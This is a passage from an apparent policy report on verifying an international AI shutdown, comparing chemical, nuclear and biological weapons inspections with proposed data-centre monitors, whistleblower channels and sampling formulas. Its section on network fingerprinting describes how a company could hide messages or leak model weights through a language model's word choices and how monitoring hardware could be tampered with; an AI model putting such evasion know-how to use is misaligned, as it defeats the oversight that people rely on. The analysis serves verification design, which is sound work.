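The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this trade-off through managed access, rules that let the host hide secrets while inspectors check compliance. Part X of the Verification Annex (reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) lists measures a host may take during a challenge inspection. The right-hand column below discusses whether an AI inspection could allow them.

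| Measure in the convention | At a data centre |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers from offices | Yes, except records of chips, power and staff shifts |
| Cover displays and equipment | Yes, if inspectors can still count chips and read meters |
| Log off computers and turn off devices that display data | No |
| Limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present | Yes, as a yes-or-no answer from a sensor |
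| Let inspectors pick a set number of buildings or rooms at random | Only as a supplement |
| In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors | Yes, if they have the right skills |

In return, the host must allow the greatest degree of access it can, within any constitutional limits on searches and property. It may take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. If it keeps something covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the hidden object is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

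Yes-or-no analysis protects a company's recipes well, because the laboratory reports only whether listed chemicals are present and not what else is in the sample. But it would not have reported the Novichok used in Salisbury in 2018, which was not yet listed. Similarly, an AI sensor that reported only whether a chip was training a model would miss forbidden inference.

Random selection works best against large violations. Suppose a site has 50 rooms and inspectors may choose 10. If forbidden work occupies five rooms, they have a 69% chance of picking at least one. The chance falls to 20% if the work occupies a single room, which could easily hold 100 chips.

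### Why a data centre cannot log off its computers

A chemical plant can log off its control room's computers to hide production data and customer names, and inspectors can still take samples from the pipes, tanks and waste water. A data centre can't protect its secrets this way, because the computers are what inspectors need to check.

Logging off also does not stop the work, because programs the user has started can keep running. An inspector would see a blank login page whether the chips behind it were idle or running a forbidden model. If the host restarted the machines, it would erase their working memory, which might hold the best evidence of what they had just been doing. The permission to turn off "data indicating devices" is just as harmful, because it could cover the power meters.

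The convention's usual remedies don't help much either. Lifting a server's cover shows inspectors that it contains eight chips, but not what the chips are computing. Seeing the chips is enough at an undeclared site, where their presence is the violation, but not at a site that is allowed to run some work.

An AI agreement would need a different rule. The host could turn screens away from inspectors, but it could not log off, restart or disconnect any machine, or change its software, until both sides had secured a record of what the machine was doing. They could seal that record and examine it later in a way that protected the contents. At a fully closed site the chips should already be powered off, so the rule would mainly protect the meters and any stored logs.

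### Managed access in nuclear inspections

The Additional Protocol also allows managed access, but on narrower grounds. A state may ask for it to prevent the spread of information that would help others build weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes how negotiators settled on these grounds in 1996 and 1997.

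Australia had wanted to add national security as a ground for managed access, and Germany had proposed classified information. The Netherlands objected that a state could label whatever it liked as classified, and neither term entered the final text. The state still decides, for example, which of its information is commercially sensitive. But managed access must not stop the IAEA from doing what the agency decides is necessary to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear work.

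The IAEA tried out its new methods in field trials before the negotiations ended. Inspectors who were already at a site got into other places there within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. The trials also tested a rule that a state should say in its declaration where it might want managed access. The agency reported that states had done this easily and that it had helped to avoid surprises during inspections.

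This is encouraging evidence that hosts who agree to cooperate can admit inspectors quickly and decide in advance what to protect, but it does not show how often inspectors would recognise hidden work behind a cover. An AI agreement could also require advance notice of what needs protection. A company would identify the rooms or machines that contain model weights when it submits its declaration, and the two sides would agree on how to check them before inspectors arrived.

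The United States, which accepted the protocol voluntarily, has much broader protection. Its safeguards agreement and its protocol both contain a national security exclusion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes this as covering any case where inspectors would gain access to activities, places or information of direct national security significance. A US procurement rule, *National security exclusion*, notes that the United States can declare such exclusions unilaterally. According to the US Code, the country will not allow inspections of these activities or include them in its declarations.

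The Department of Defense's *DoDI 2060.03* (2019) sets procedures for using the exclusion and for managed access at or near sensitive sites. An older department instruction required managed access during every IAEA visit and applied the exclusion wherever managed access was not enough to keep inspectors away from such sites.

The exclusion does limited damage in nuclear safeguards, because the treaty already allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. In an AI shutdown, the same exclusion would exempt the places where a government is most likely to keep using the models. It also covers declarations, so inspectors would not know how many chips it exempted. Managed access at a defence ministry's data centre would be slow and unpleasant for both sides, but inspectors would at least have a chip count to check.

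### Recording traffic as fingerprints

Managed access relies on inspectors agreeing not to look at secrets. Several AI proposals would instead use equipment that never shows them the secrets. The most detailed, a June 2026 design by Cankaya and colleagues, uses network taps that give inspectors only digital fingerprints of a data centre's traffic.

Each side fears a different trick. The company fears that the device will pass its data to the inspectors, and the inspectors fear that the company will smuggle out results in a form the fingerprints do not capture. The device deals with both in stages:

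1. It overwrites the parts of each data packet's address label in which someone could hide a message. Neither side may choose the replacement values, so each commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them cannot carry a code.
3. It calculates one fingerprint for the contents of each group of packets. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the company a copy of everything the inspectors receive.

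The inspectors learn when data passed and what its fingerprint was. Nobody can compute the text from its fingerprint, but an inspector could guess the text and check whether the fingerprint matches. If each fingerprint covered a single token in a standard wrapper, there would be only about 200,000 possibilities, and a computer could quickly try them all. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or taking one fingerprint for about every 100 packets.

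More information can leak in the other direction. A language model often has several acceptable next words, and a company could hide messages in the choice between them. The researchers estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get through even if inspectors reran the work to check it. In their worst case, with 200,000 chips, that would be enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per token, 500 exempted chips producing 1,000 tokens a second each could leak about 540 megabytes a day if all their output left the building. That is slow for stealing a large model, but far more than a secret project would need to report its conclusions.

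The remedy is to make the model's output exactly repeatable, so that any deliberate choice shows up as a mismatch. Developers have done this on fixed hardware and software, and DeepSeek released code for it in 2026.

Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other, but both have to trust the splitters, which are simple optical parts, and the guards who make sure that no other cable or radio link leaves the building. The company also has to store the original data. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, the researchers estimate that hard drives for a year's records would cost at most about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

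So far they have run only a small software simulation, at about 39 megabits per second, while a single typical link at the edge of a data centre is roughly 2,500 times as fast. They argue that existing equipment can handle the full speed, but nobody has yet assembled the parts and let experts attack the finished system.

### Analysis on a jointly secured computer

A matching fingerprint shows that the company's record is the original, but not whether the work it describes was allowed. Someone or something has to examine the contents to determine that, and the company will not want a foreign inspector to do it.

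The proposed solution is a small, separate group of chips at a site that both sides guard. The inspectors choose some fingerprints, and the company loads the matching inputs, outputs and model. These chips rerun the work and check whether it produces the same fingerprints. A program then tests whether the work complies with the rules. The inspectors see two answers: whether the record matched and whether the work was permitted.

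A few of those answers reveal little. But an inspector who could ask unlimited questions might reconstruct a secret piece by piece, so an agreement would have to limit the number and type of tests. The larger danger is that the computer itself has been tampered with. A hidden circuit could copy the company's weights or let forbidden work pass inspection. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify chips, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. One way around this is to assume that the chips are untrustworthy and control everything that enters or leaves the room.

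Baker and colleagues listed building such computers among the open tasks in July 2025. Designing the compliance test may be harder than building the hardware. A program can confirm fairly easily that a job used the declared model, but deciding whether a long session was a safety test or secret research requires judgement. Cankaya and colleagues do not address that question in their design. A narrow exemption, such as one covering only a named set of test questions, would make the program's task much easier.

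### Sensors that report only a verdict

The simplest option is a sealed box that measures a chip's power supply, analyses the readings inside and reports only "normal" or "alarm". It is the closest equivalent to the yes-or-no chemical analysis. The raw readings would show when a company runs its experiments and how long they last, so the box must not pass them on.

The more often the box reports, the more its verdicts could reveal. A verdict every five seconds is 17,280 a day, and their pattern could reveal something about the company's routine. One verdict a day, covering everything since the last, reveals almost nothing but could delay an alarm by up to 24 hours. At a closed site, an honest owner's box would always report "normal" apart from false alarms, so the owner could let it report every few seconds without revealing any secrets.

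The owner has to trust that the box has no hidden memory or transmitter, and the inspectors have to trust that nobody has tampered with it or with the readings used to train it. The two sides could choose boxes at random from a batch, install some and take the rest apart. The power-monitoring experiments on single chips have tested the analysis, but not in a sealed device that both sides accept. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures as work still to do.

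### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, doubts that better technology will settle the matter. One of his examples is the 1963 negotiation of a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections, with the Soviet Union offering three a year and the United States wanting seven. These numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

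In AI, Daley expects the difficulties to make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Better analysis removes some of that doubt, but it can also extract more secrets from the same data, including old data the rival has stored. The monitored state then becomes more cautious about granting access. Meanwhile, opponents of the agreement in the rival state cite the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks, which would require still more access.

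A better monitor could prevent an agreement. Suppose inspectors need eight sensors at a site and the host will accept up to ten. New software then lets the inspectors do the same job with six. But the host realises that the software could also be used to work out its research schedule from the readings, so it will now accept only four. Agreement is now impossible because the host will accept fewer sensors than the inspectors need. If the host's limit had fallen only to seven, they could still have agreed.

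The result depends on which number falls faster, and Daley doesn't measure either. His argument shows that there is a risk, but it doesn't establish a general rule. He is also writing about an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs, under which most of the chips would keep running and inspecting them could expose secrets.

Baker and colleagues are more optimistic. They looked for obstacles to each of their six verification methods and found a plausible answer to every one. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI while keeping models, data and code confidential, if research makes significant progress. They ask whether engineers could build a monitor that protects secrets, whereas Daley asks whether governments would accept it and agree on how much doubt to tolerate.

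The two views converge on what Daley calls filterability. He wants the inspected side to be able to check what a monitor collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on a promise. The splitter in Cankaya and colleagues' design partly allows this, because the company sees every fingerprint the inspectors receive. But no device can stop a rival from combining those records with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power data, and Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable.

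For a total shutdown, Baker and colleagues' optimism seems justified at declared sites, because even better software cannot extract much from an unplugged chip's power readings. Daley's warning applies more to sites with exemptions, where the readings reflect real work. It applies most to the search for undeclared sites, since a government would have to hand over national power records or open military buildings that may have nothing to do with AI.

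Privacy technology also cannot make a government want to stop. Lamberth and Scharre point out that states have banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are more useful to them. A government that considers its internal AI models decisive may refuse even an inspection that would expose none of its secrets.

Daley wants trials before governments need the results, as do Baker and colleagues. Daley proposes that independent teams attack the monitors and measure what the monitors detect and what they leak, including after repeated questions. He cites the scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system. That would be too slow for AI, so he suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially or in separate countries. Starting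 with the fingerprinting device would be cheap.

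## Judging a shutdown when there is no right to inspect

A government can refuse every sensor and inspector described so far. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) shows what outsiders can still learn without inspections, because it has never given anyone a right to inspect. The Soviet Union belonged to the convention while it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history and denied having one.

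### One programme ended and another grew

On 25 November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. It destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the plants (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Britain had proposed a treaty with on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed the verification provisions when they negotiated the final text.

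At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme. In 1973 they set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed biological weapons and the means to produce them. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran other parts of the programme. The whole programme had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the facilities were reserve factories, which together could have begun making thousands of tonnes of agent within a year of an order. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history, puts the number of people involved at 65,000 over 65 years.

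The United States had stopped but could not prove it. After the announcement, the FBI and the US Army made matters worse by using a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that a secret American programme was continuing. The White House found out in 1971, and the messages ended that year. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and concluded that the deception had not influenced their decision to break the treaty. Soviet intelligence never found the supposed programme.

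Even a visit did not settle the question. In December 1991 Soviet experts toured four American sites, saw derelict filling lines, old fermenters and dilapidated storage bunkers, and claimed that the United States was keeping a capability in reserve. An AI company that had honestly switched off its chips but kept them would face the same suspicion.

### Mapping the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After reports reached the Western press in early 1980, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the analysts found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and learned that the defence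 minister had visited Sverdlovsk. This evidence suggested an accident but did not show what had happened.

In 1988 Soviet doctors presented their account of the Sverdlovsk outbreak in the United States. They described 96 cases, attributing 79 to eating infected meat and 17 to skin contact. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) recall in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that those of them who attended found the account plausible but wanted more evidence. The team could not begin work in the city until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

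The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used a list of the dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate families. They also interviewed relatives, read gravestones and studied pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They worked out where the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients whose homes and workplaces they knew, 60 had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about 4 km from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away.

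Meselson and colleagues used the wind direction to date the release to Monday 2 April. Five patients from other parts of the city had attended army reserve classes next to Compound 19 that began that day. The wind blew along the strip where people died from early morning until evening that Monday, but seldom came from that direction during the rest of April. Bad meat would not have killed people in a line downwind of a military laboratory. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped from the compound into the air.

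This disproved the official explanation but gave little information about the size or purpose of the Soviet programme. Officers at the compound claimed they had been working on a vaccine. Researchers took 13 years to get to Sverdlovsk, and they succeeded because families and doctors had kept evidence the KGB had failed to collect. An accident could also expose secret AI use, for example if an AI agent attacked computers outside the company, but a verifier can't count on one happening.

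### Pasechnik, Alibek and the trilateral visits

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He revealed a programme ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits that followed, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that Britain and the United States had built up an impressive file by the mid-1980s. But their leaders paid attention only when a credible insider came forward.

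American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about the programme on as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg writes that Soviet documents show President Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it, but Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. He invited the two countries to see Biopreparat sites, but the sides first had to negotiate which sites the team would visit, how long it could stay and which vaccinations it needed. Kelly believes the negotiations gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

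The team visited four institutes in January 1991:

- At Obolensk, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers.
- At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them.
- In Leningrad, at Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that milling machines were for grinding salt.
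- The fourth visit was to an immunology institute at Chekhov.

The visitors could challenge such explanations because Pasechnik had told them what to expect. Ken Alibek (then Kanatjan Alibekov), a deputy director of Biopreparat, also defected in 1992. He had been on the Soviet side during the visits and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to end it. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a new series of visits. Russia would open any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. In October 1993 and January 1994 the visitors found large production halls in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols and space for weapons-filling lines. But the visitors and the Russians disagreed about where a site ended.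 Two of the plants shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations, and the Russians would open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up visits to other sites.

Russia also insisted on return visits, including two to plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its secrets that it agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have compromised commercial interests, but they alarmed the American drug industry.

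The process ended because Russia would not open its military laboratories or fully account for the past, and because American and British leaders had other business with Russia that they were more likely to settle. The last step was an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister, which Washington did not answer. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

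The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the places the team saw, but they could not show whether the programme had ended. Managed access did not help, because it depends on a high level of cooperation. Each locked door came with an implausible explanation and increased suspicion. Without an insider, a similar tour of AI companies would provide even weaker evidence, because a server looks the same whatever it runs, while a milling machine that can produce fine powder is unusual in a salt works.

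### What the convention offers instead of inspection

Under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, members consult each other about problems. If that fails, Article VI lets a member complain to the United Nations Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto an investigation. Kelly expected Russia to veto any inquiry into its own programme. Russia made the first complaint under Article VI in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories. On 2 November, only Russia and China voted for an inquiry. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained.

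The UN Secretary-General can also investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but only with the consent of the state concerned. Such an investigation would be little help with a programme whose weapons had never been used. Similarly, a verifier who could investigate only AI incidents would learn nothing about models that had caused none.

Members also exchange annual reports called confidence-building measures, which they agreed on in 1986 and expanded in 1991. The topics include high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks, defence research and past weapons programmes. The reports are not legally binding. No more than half the members submitted one in any year before 2021, according to *BWC confidence building measures*, and no body is formally responsible for compiling or analysing them. Members last changed the forms in 2011, and only slightly, according to a United Nations briefing.

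States can leave the most important information out of their reports. Kelly found the form on past programmes too brief to show how large a programme had been or what it had achieved. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed secret American defence projects. In one, the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment to see whether someone could do so unnoticed. The factory made only harmless bacteria. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, cites diplomatic sources who said that the United States had not included the work in its annual reports. The American government considered the projects legal, but leaving them out made them look worse.

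Voluntary reports from AI companies would have the same weaknesses. They could still be useful if each company had to describe its internal use in detail and sign the description, because a detailed statement is easier to disprove than a vague promise. For example, if a company stated that a particular hall had been off since March, an employee or a power bill could show otherwise.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

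In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would have given the convention an inspectorate. By spring 2001 they had a complete draft, prepared by the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary. It combined three elements:

- **Declarations.** Each year members would have to report facilities such as defence laboratories, high-security laboratories and certain production plants.
- **Visits.** Inspectors would choose some of the declared sites at random, give about two weeks' notice and stay for two days. The host would control what they saw.
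- **Investigations.** A member could request one at a suspected facility, declared or not, but a majority of the new body's executive council would have to approve it, a harder test than for a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft biological weapons protocol. He said it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The Arms Control Association reported that the United States would not support the text even with changes. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that other governments knew the United States disliked the draft, but few expected it to reject the negotiations as well.

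Supporters of the protocol wanted visits to make a government that was considering a secret programme less confident of hiding it, though they did not expect a two-day visit to prove that a state was complying. The government would have to prepare a cover story that could survive a visit if it used a declared site for weapons, and would risk an investigation if it used an undeclared one. Rissanen adds that an inspectorate would have left less room for loose accusations, because it could have checked them.

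Kelly's account contains evidence for both sides. Before the January 1991 visits, the Soviet hosts had more time to prepare than the protocol would have given them, and the visitors still found equipment that did not fit the explanations. The visits of 1993 and 1994 are weaker evidence for the protocol, because the hosts had one to three days' notice instead of the two weeks the protocol would have given. In both rounds the visitors had information from defectors, which ordinary inspectors would not have had. The American concern about business secrets was real, since Pfizer's anger contributed to the rejection. It is less clear how much the protocol's visits would have exposed, because the host could have kept inspectors away from anything sensitive.

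The talks might have failed even with American support, because some states were refusing to accept any text until the others met their demands. But the United States also prevented a fresh start. At a conference in December 2001, less than two hours before it was due to end, the United States proposed annual meetings if members ended the negotiating mandate. The other delegations were dismayed, and the conference adjourned for 11 months.

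AI negotiators would probably have the same argument. Visits with two weeks' notice would come too late to catch a model running, but they could make it harder to keep 10,000 undeclared chips at a site that inspectors had the right to enter. Whether that is worth the intrusion depends on how much the other methods can already detect, so an AI agreement should not rely on visits alone.

### The Working Group in December 2026

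Members of the BWC took up verification again in 2022, when they created a Working Group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate allows it to consider legally binding measures. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification as one of seven topics.

By the end of August 2026, delegates to the BWC working group had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text of the final report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates how close the group is to success, because it decides by consensus. A single state can block the report, and no state has to stand by the agreed passages if the whole text fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned wording about legally binding verification. Members were also still divided over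 controls on exports of biological materials and equipment, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

The draft would set up another working group, open to all members, to continue discussing verification, but it would not create an inspectorate. According to a United Nations transcript, a compromise proposed in August would have that group discuss prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery.

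The Working Group's last session began on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the week by warning that AI could greatly increase the biological threat, Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reported. Any report the group agrees on will go to a conference of all members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could implode if the group does not agree on one. Even if the session succeeds, members will still be discussing how to verify the convention, which opened for signature 54 years ago.

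### How long insiders kept the secret

Pasechnik spoke 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. Two other weapons programmes, or the most important parts of them, also stayed hidden until an insider exposed them.

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed the Novichok nerve agents, one of which was used to poison the Skripals in Salisbury in 2018. His job included checking that the institute released no traces that foreign spies could detect. He told Russian newspapers in 1991, and again in a better-known article in September 1992, that the institute had developed a new class of chemical weapons while the government was negotiating a ban on such weapons. Russia arrested him for revealing state secrets and put him on trial, then dropped the case in 1994. The Chemical Weapons Convention's members added Novichok agents to its lists 28 years after his warning.

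Inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Faced with the import records, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents. It denied having put them into weapons until Hussein Kamel fled the country in August, and then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads. His flight also led the government to hand over its nuclear documents. Kelly writes that Iraq and Russia both denied everything until a defector gave a credible account, which is not quite right for Iraq because it had admitted making the agents before Kamel left.

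| Secret | Work began | Main insider | Years hidden | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons after the treaty | 1972 | Pasechnik, 1989 | 17 | Up to 65,000 over the programme's whole history |
| Novichok agents | Early 1970s | Mirzayanov, 1991–92 | About 20 | No reliable count |
| Iraqi biological weapons | Mid-1980s | Kamel, 1995 | About 10 | No reliable count |

The Soviet case shows that a program can stay secret even when tens of thousands of people work on it. Most of them probably knew only their own part, and many may have believed the civilian cover story. They also could not travel freely, and anyone who talked risked prison. These three secrets all came out eventually, so we cannot infer from them how many others never did.

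Insiders can also mislead. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had built germ factories on lorries. The United States presented his story to the Security Council in February 2003 as part of its case for war, but he admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. Kamel, by contrast, had told inspectors in 1995 that Iraq destroyed its banned weapons in 1991, which searches after the war largely confirmed. American and British officials cited his defection as evidence of Iraqi deception but did not mention this statement.

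Pasechnik's account was more useful because others could test it. He named sites, satellite images showed them, and visitors later found the equipment he had described. A verifier should therefore ask an AI insider for details it can check independently, such as a building, a date and a server's serial number.

### Whistleblowers and interviews at AI companies

Baker and colleagues described six ways to verify an AI agreement in 2025, including whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Whistleblower programmes serve people who have already decided to speak and need protection and somewhere to report. Interviews also reach employees who would never come forward but might hesitate to lie when an inspector asks a direct question.

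A total shutdown makes many more people useful as witnesses. Few outsiders at a Soviet institute could have told weapons research from vaccine research. But an electrician, a cleaner or a cooling engineer can tell that a data centre is running, and under a total shutdown that alone is worth reporting. If the rules allow some uses, a running data centre may be legal, so the electrician's evidence is much less useful and the verifier needs someone who knows what the chips are doing.

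Interviews work only if people can talk freely. Before the 2003 war, the Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to question anyone in private and to take people and their families abroad for interviews. On 7 March, Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, reported that only ten of the 38 people asked for private interviews had accepted on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week, when war was close. An AI verifier would likewise need to choose whom to interview and keep the company's lawyers out of the room. It should interview enough people that the company could not tell who had revealed what.

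California already protects some AI whistleblowers. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers who can act on it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection has limits that would matter in a shutdown:

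- It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Electricians and most programmers fall outside it, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected crime or other breach of the law.
- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Secretly running a model after promising to stop might be neither.
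- It does not protect reports to a foreign government or an international inspectorate.

SB 53 requires large developers to send regular summaries to the state of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. If a company declared a shutdown, an employee's account could be compared with what the company had told the state.

None of this would help much if a government were running the models. An official who told a foreign inspectorate about them could go to prison for revealing state secrets, as Mirzayanov nearly did. An agreement would have to require each state to exempt such reports from its secrecy laws. A cheating state might ignore the exemption, so the verifier should also be able to offer witnesses and their families a home abroad.

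### Why a small team leaves fewer witnesses

The chance that someone speaks depends on how many people know. The Soviet programme gives a very rough lower estimate of how often insiders come forward. If 30,000 people worked on it in an average year from 1972 to 1989, and only Pasechnik gave an account that convinced other governments, the rate was one such account per 510,000 person-years. Employees in an open society, who can resign, hire a lawyer and call a journalist, would surely speak more often. The table therefore also shows the results if one person in 1,000 or one in 100 came forward each year.

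| People who know | Chance of a report within a year, at 1 in 500,000 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 860 | 0.2% | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 10% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 1% | 10% |

By the cautious estimate used earlier for the threshold, 100 chips can do the work of 860 people. If a company hired 860 people for a secret project, and each had a 1-in-100 chance of reporting it each year, the secret would almost certainly come out within a year. If ten people ran the same project with AI agents doing the rest of the work, it would have a 90% chance of staying secret for the year. The real chance is probably higher, because an owner who needs only ten people can choose the most loyal.

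Interviews have the same problem. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and ten of them know about the project. If inspectors interview 50 people at random, they have a 40% chance of reaching at least one of the ten, and anyone they reach may lie. They would do better to select people by job, starting with those who have administrator access to the computers or who manage the chips.

The AI agents doing the work could in principle report it, but a verifier could not rely on them because the owner controls their training, instructions and connection to the outside world.

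A project that relies on AI for most of its labour may have only a small research team, but it still needs chips, which other people have to sell, deliver, install and repair. These workers may not know what the project is for, but they can say where the chips went. A verifier should therefore put more effort into reaching suppliers and technicians than into finding a researcher willing to talk.

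## Deciding what the evidence supports and how to respond

Once the inspections, interviews and satellite searches are over, somebody has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim that a shutdown took place. That evidence will usually consist of many checks that found nothing. The IAEA makes this kind of judgement every year about each state it inspects, and words it carefully.

### How the IAEA reaches its broader conclusion

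The IAEA's most favourable finding, the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. Only states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol can receive it. A report to the agency's board by the IAEA (2014) describes the process:

1. Analysts work out the possible routes to a bomb and list what inspectors must be able to detect on each, such as someone removing spent fuel from a declared reactor.
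2. For each item they choose a check, and preferably more than one. Steps close to a usable weapon get priority.
3. Inspectors carry out the checks under an annual plan and ask the state about anything that does not fit.
4. If they have done enough checks and found "no indication" of diverted material or undeclared work, the agency draws the conclusion. It reconsiders the conclusion every year.

Finding nothing suspicious is therefore not enough, because inspectors must also have been able to look. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that, for 2025, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, as it had for 2024, and was still evaluating 63 others. Ukraine did not receive it, although the agency had found nothing there to suggest a weapons risk. Conditions outside Ukraine's control had kept inspectors from checking some of its declared material.

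Inspectors cannot search every building and could miss something in those they do search, so the agency does not claim to have proved that a state has no secret programme, nor does it give a probability. Japan, with its large nuclear industry, and the Holy See, with none, have received the same conclusion, though a secret programme would be far easier to hide in Japan. A state that receives this conclusion may get fewer routine inspections, so a mistaken conclusion can make later cheating easier.

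Trapp and Tang point out that the OPCW does not regularly issue conclusions about whether each member is complying. Governments make their own assessments, partly from OPCW data. The United States sends Congress an annual report on countries whose compliance it cannot certify, but other governments often dispute such reports.

An AI verifier could be more specific than the IAEA by stating how large a violation its checks would have caught, over what period and with what probability. Two standard calculations help with this, one for declared sites and one for searches.

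### How many racks to inspect

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 racks, the cabinets that hold its servers, and the owner has provided a log for each. Inspectors want to know how many racks to check at random to have a good chance of finding a false log. The approximate answer is:

racks to inspect = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

N is the total number of racks, d is the number with false logs, and β is the chance the verifier will accept of missing all the false logs. If inspectors check n racks, they have a chance of about 1 − n/N of missing any given false log, and about (1 − n/N)^d of missing all d. Setting this last expression equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

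With 10 false logs and an accepted miss probability of 5%, inspectors need to check 259 racks. The table shows how the answer changes.

| Racks with false logs | To accept a 20% chance of missing them all | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 30 | 45 |
| 10 | 149 | 259 | 369 |
| 4 | 331 | 527 | 684 |
| 1 | 800 | 950 | 990 |

If each rack holds four servers of eight chips, the proposed significant quantity of 100 chips fits into four racks. Inspectors would have to check more than half the site's racks to have a 95% chance of catching a violation of that size.

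The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a false log when they check its rack. In the main example, if they recognised only half of the false logs, they would need to check 518 racks instead of 259. The formula also assumes that the owner cannot correct a log after learning which racks the inspectors have picked.

### What it means to search and find nothing

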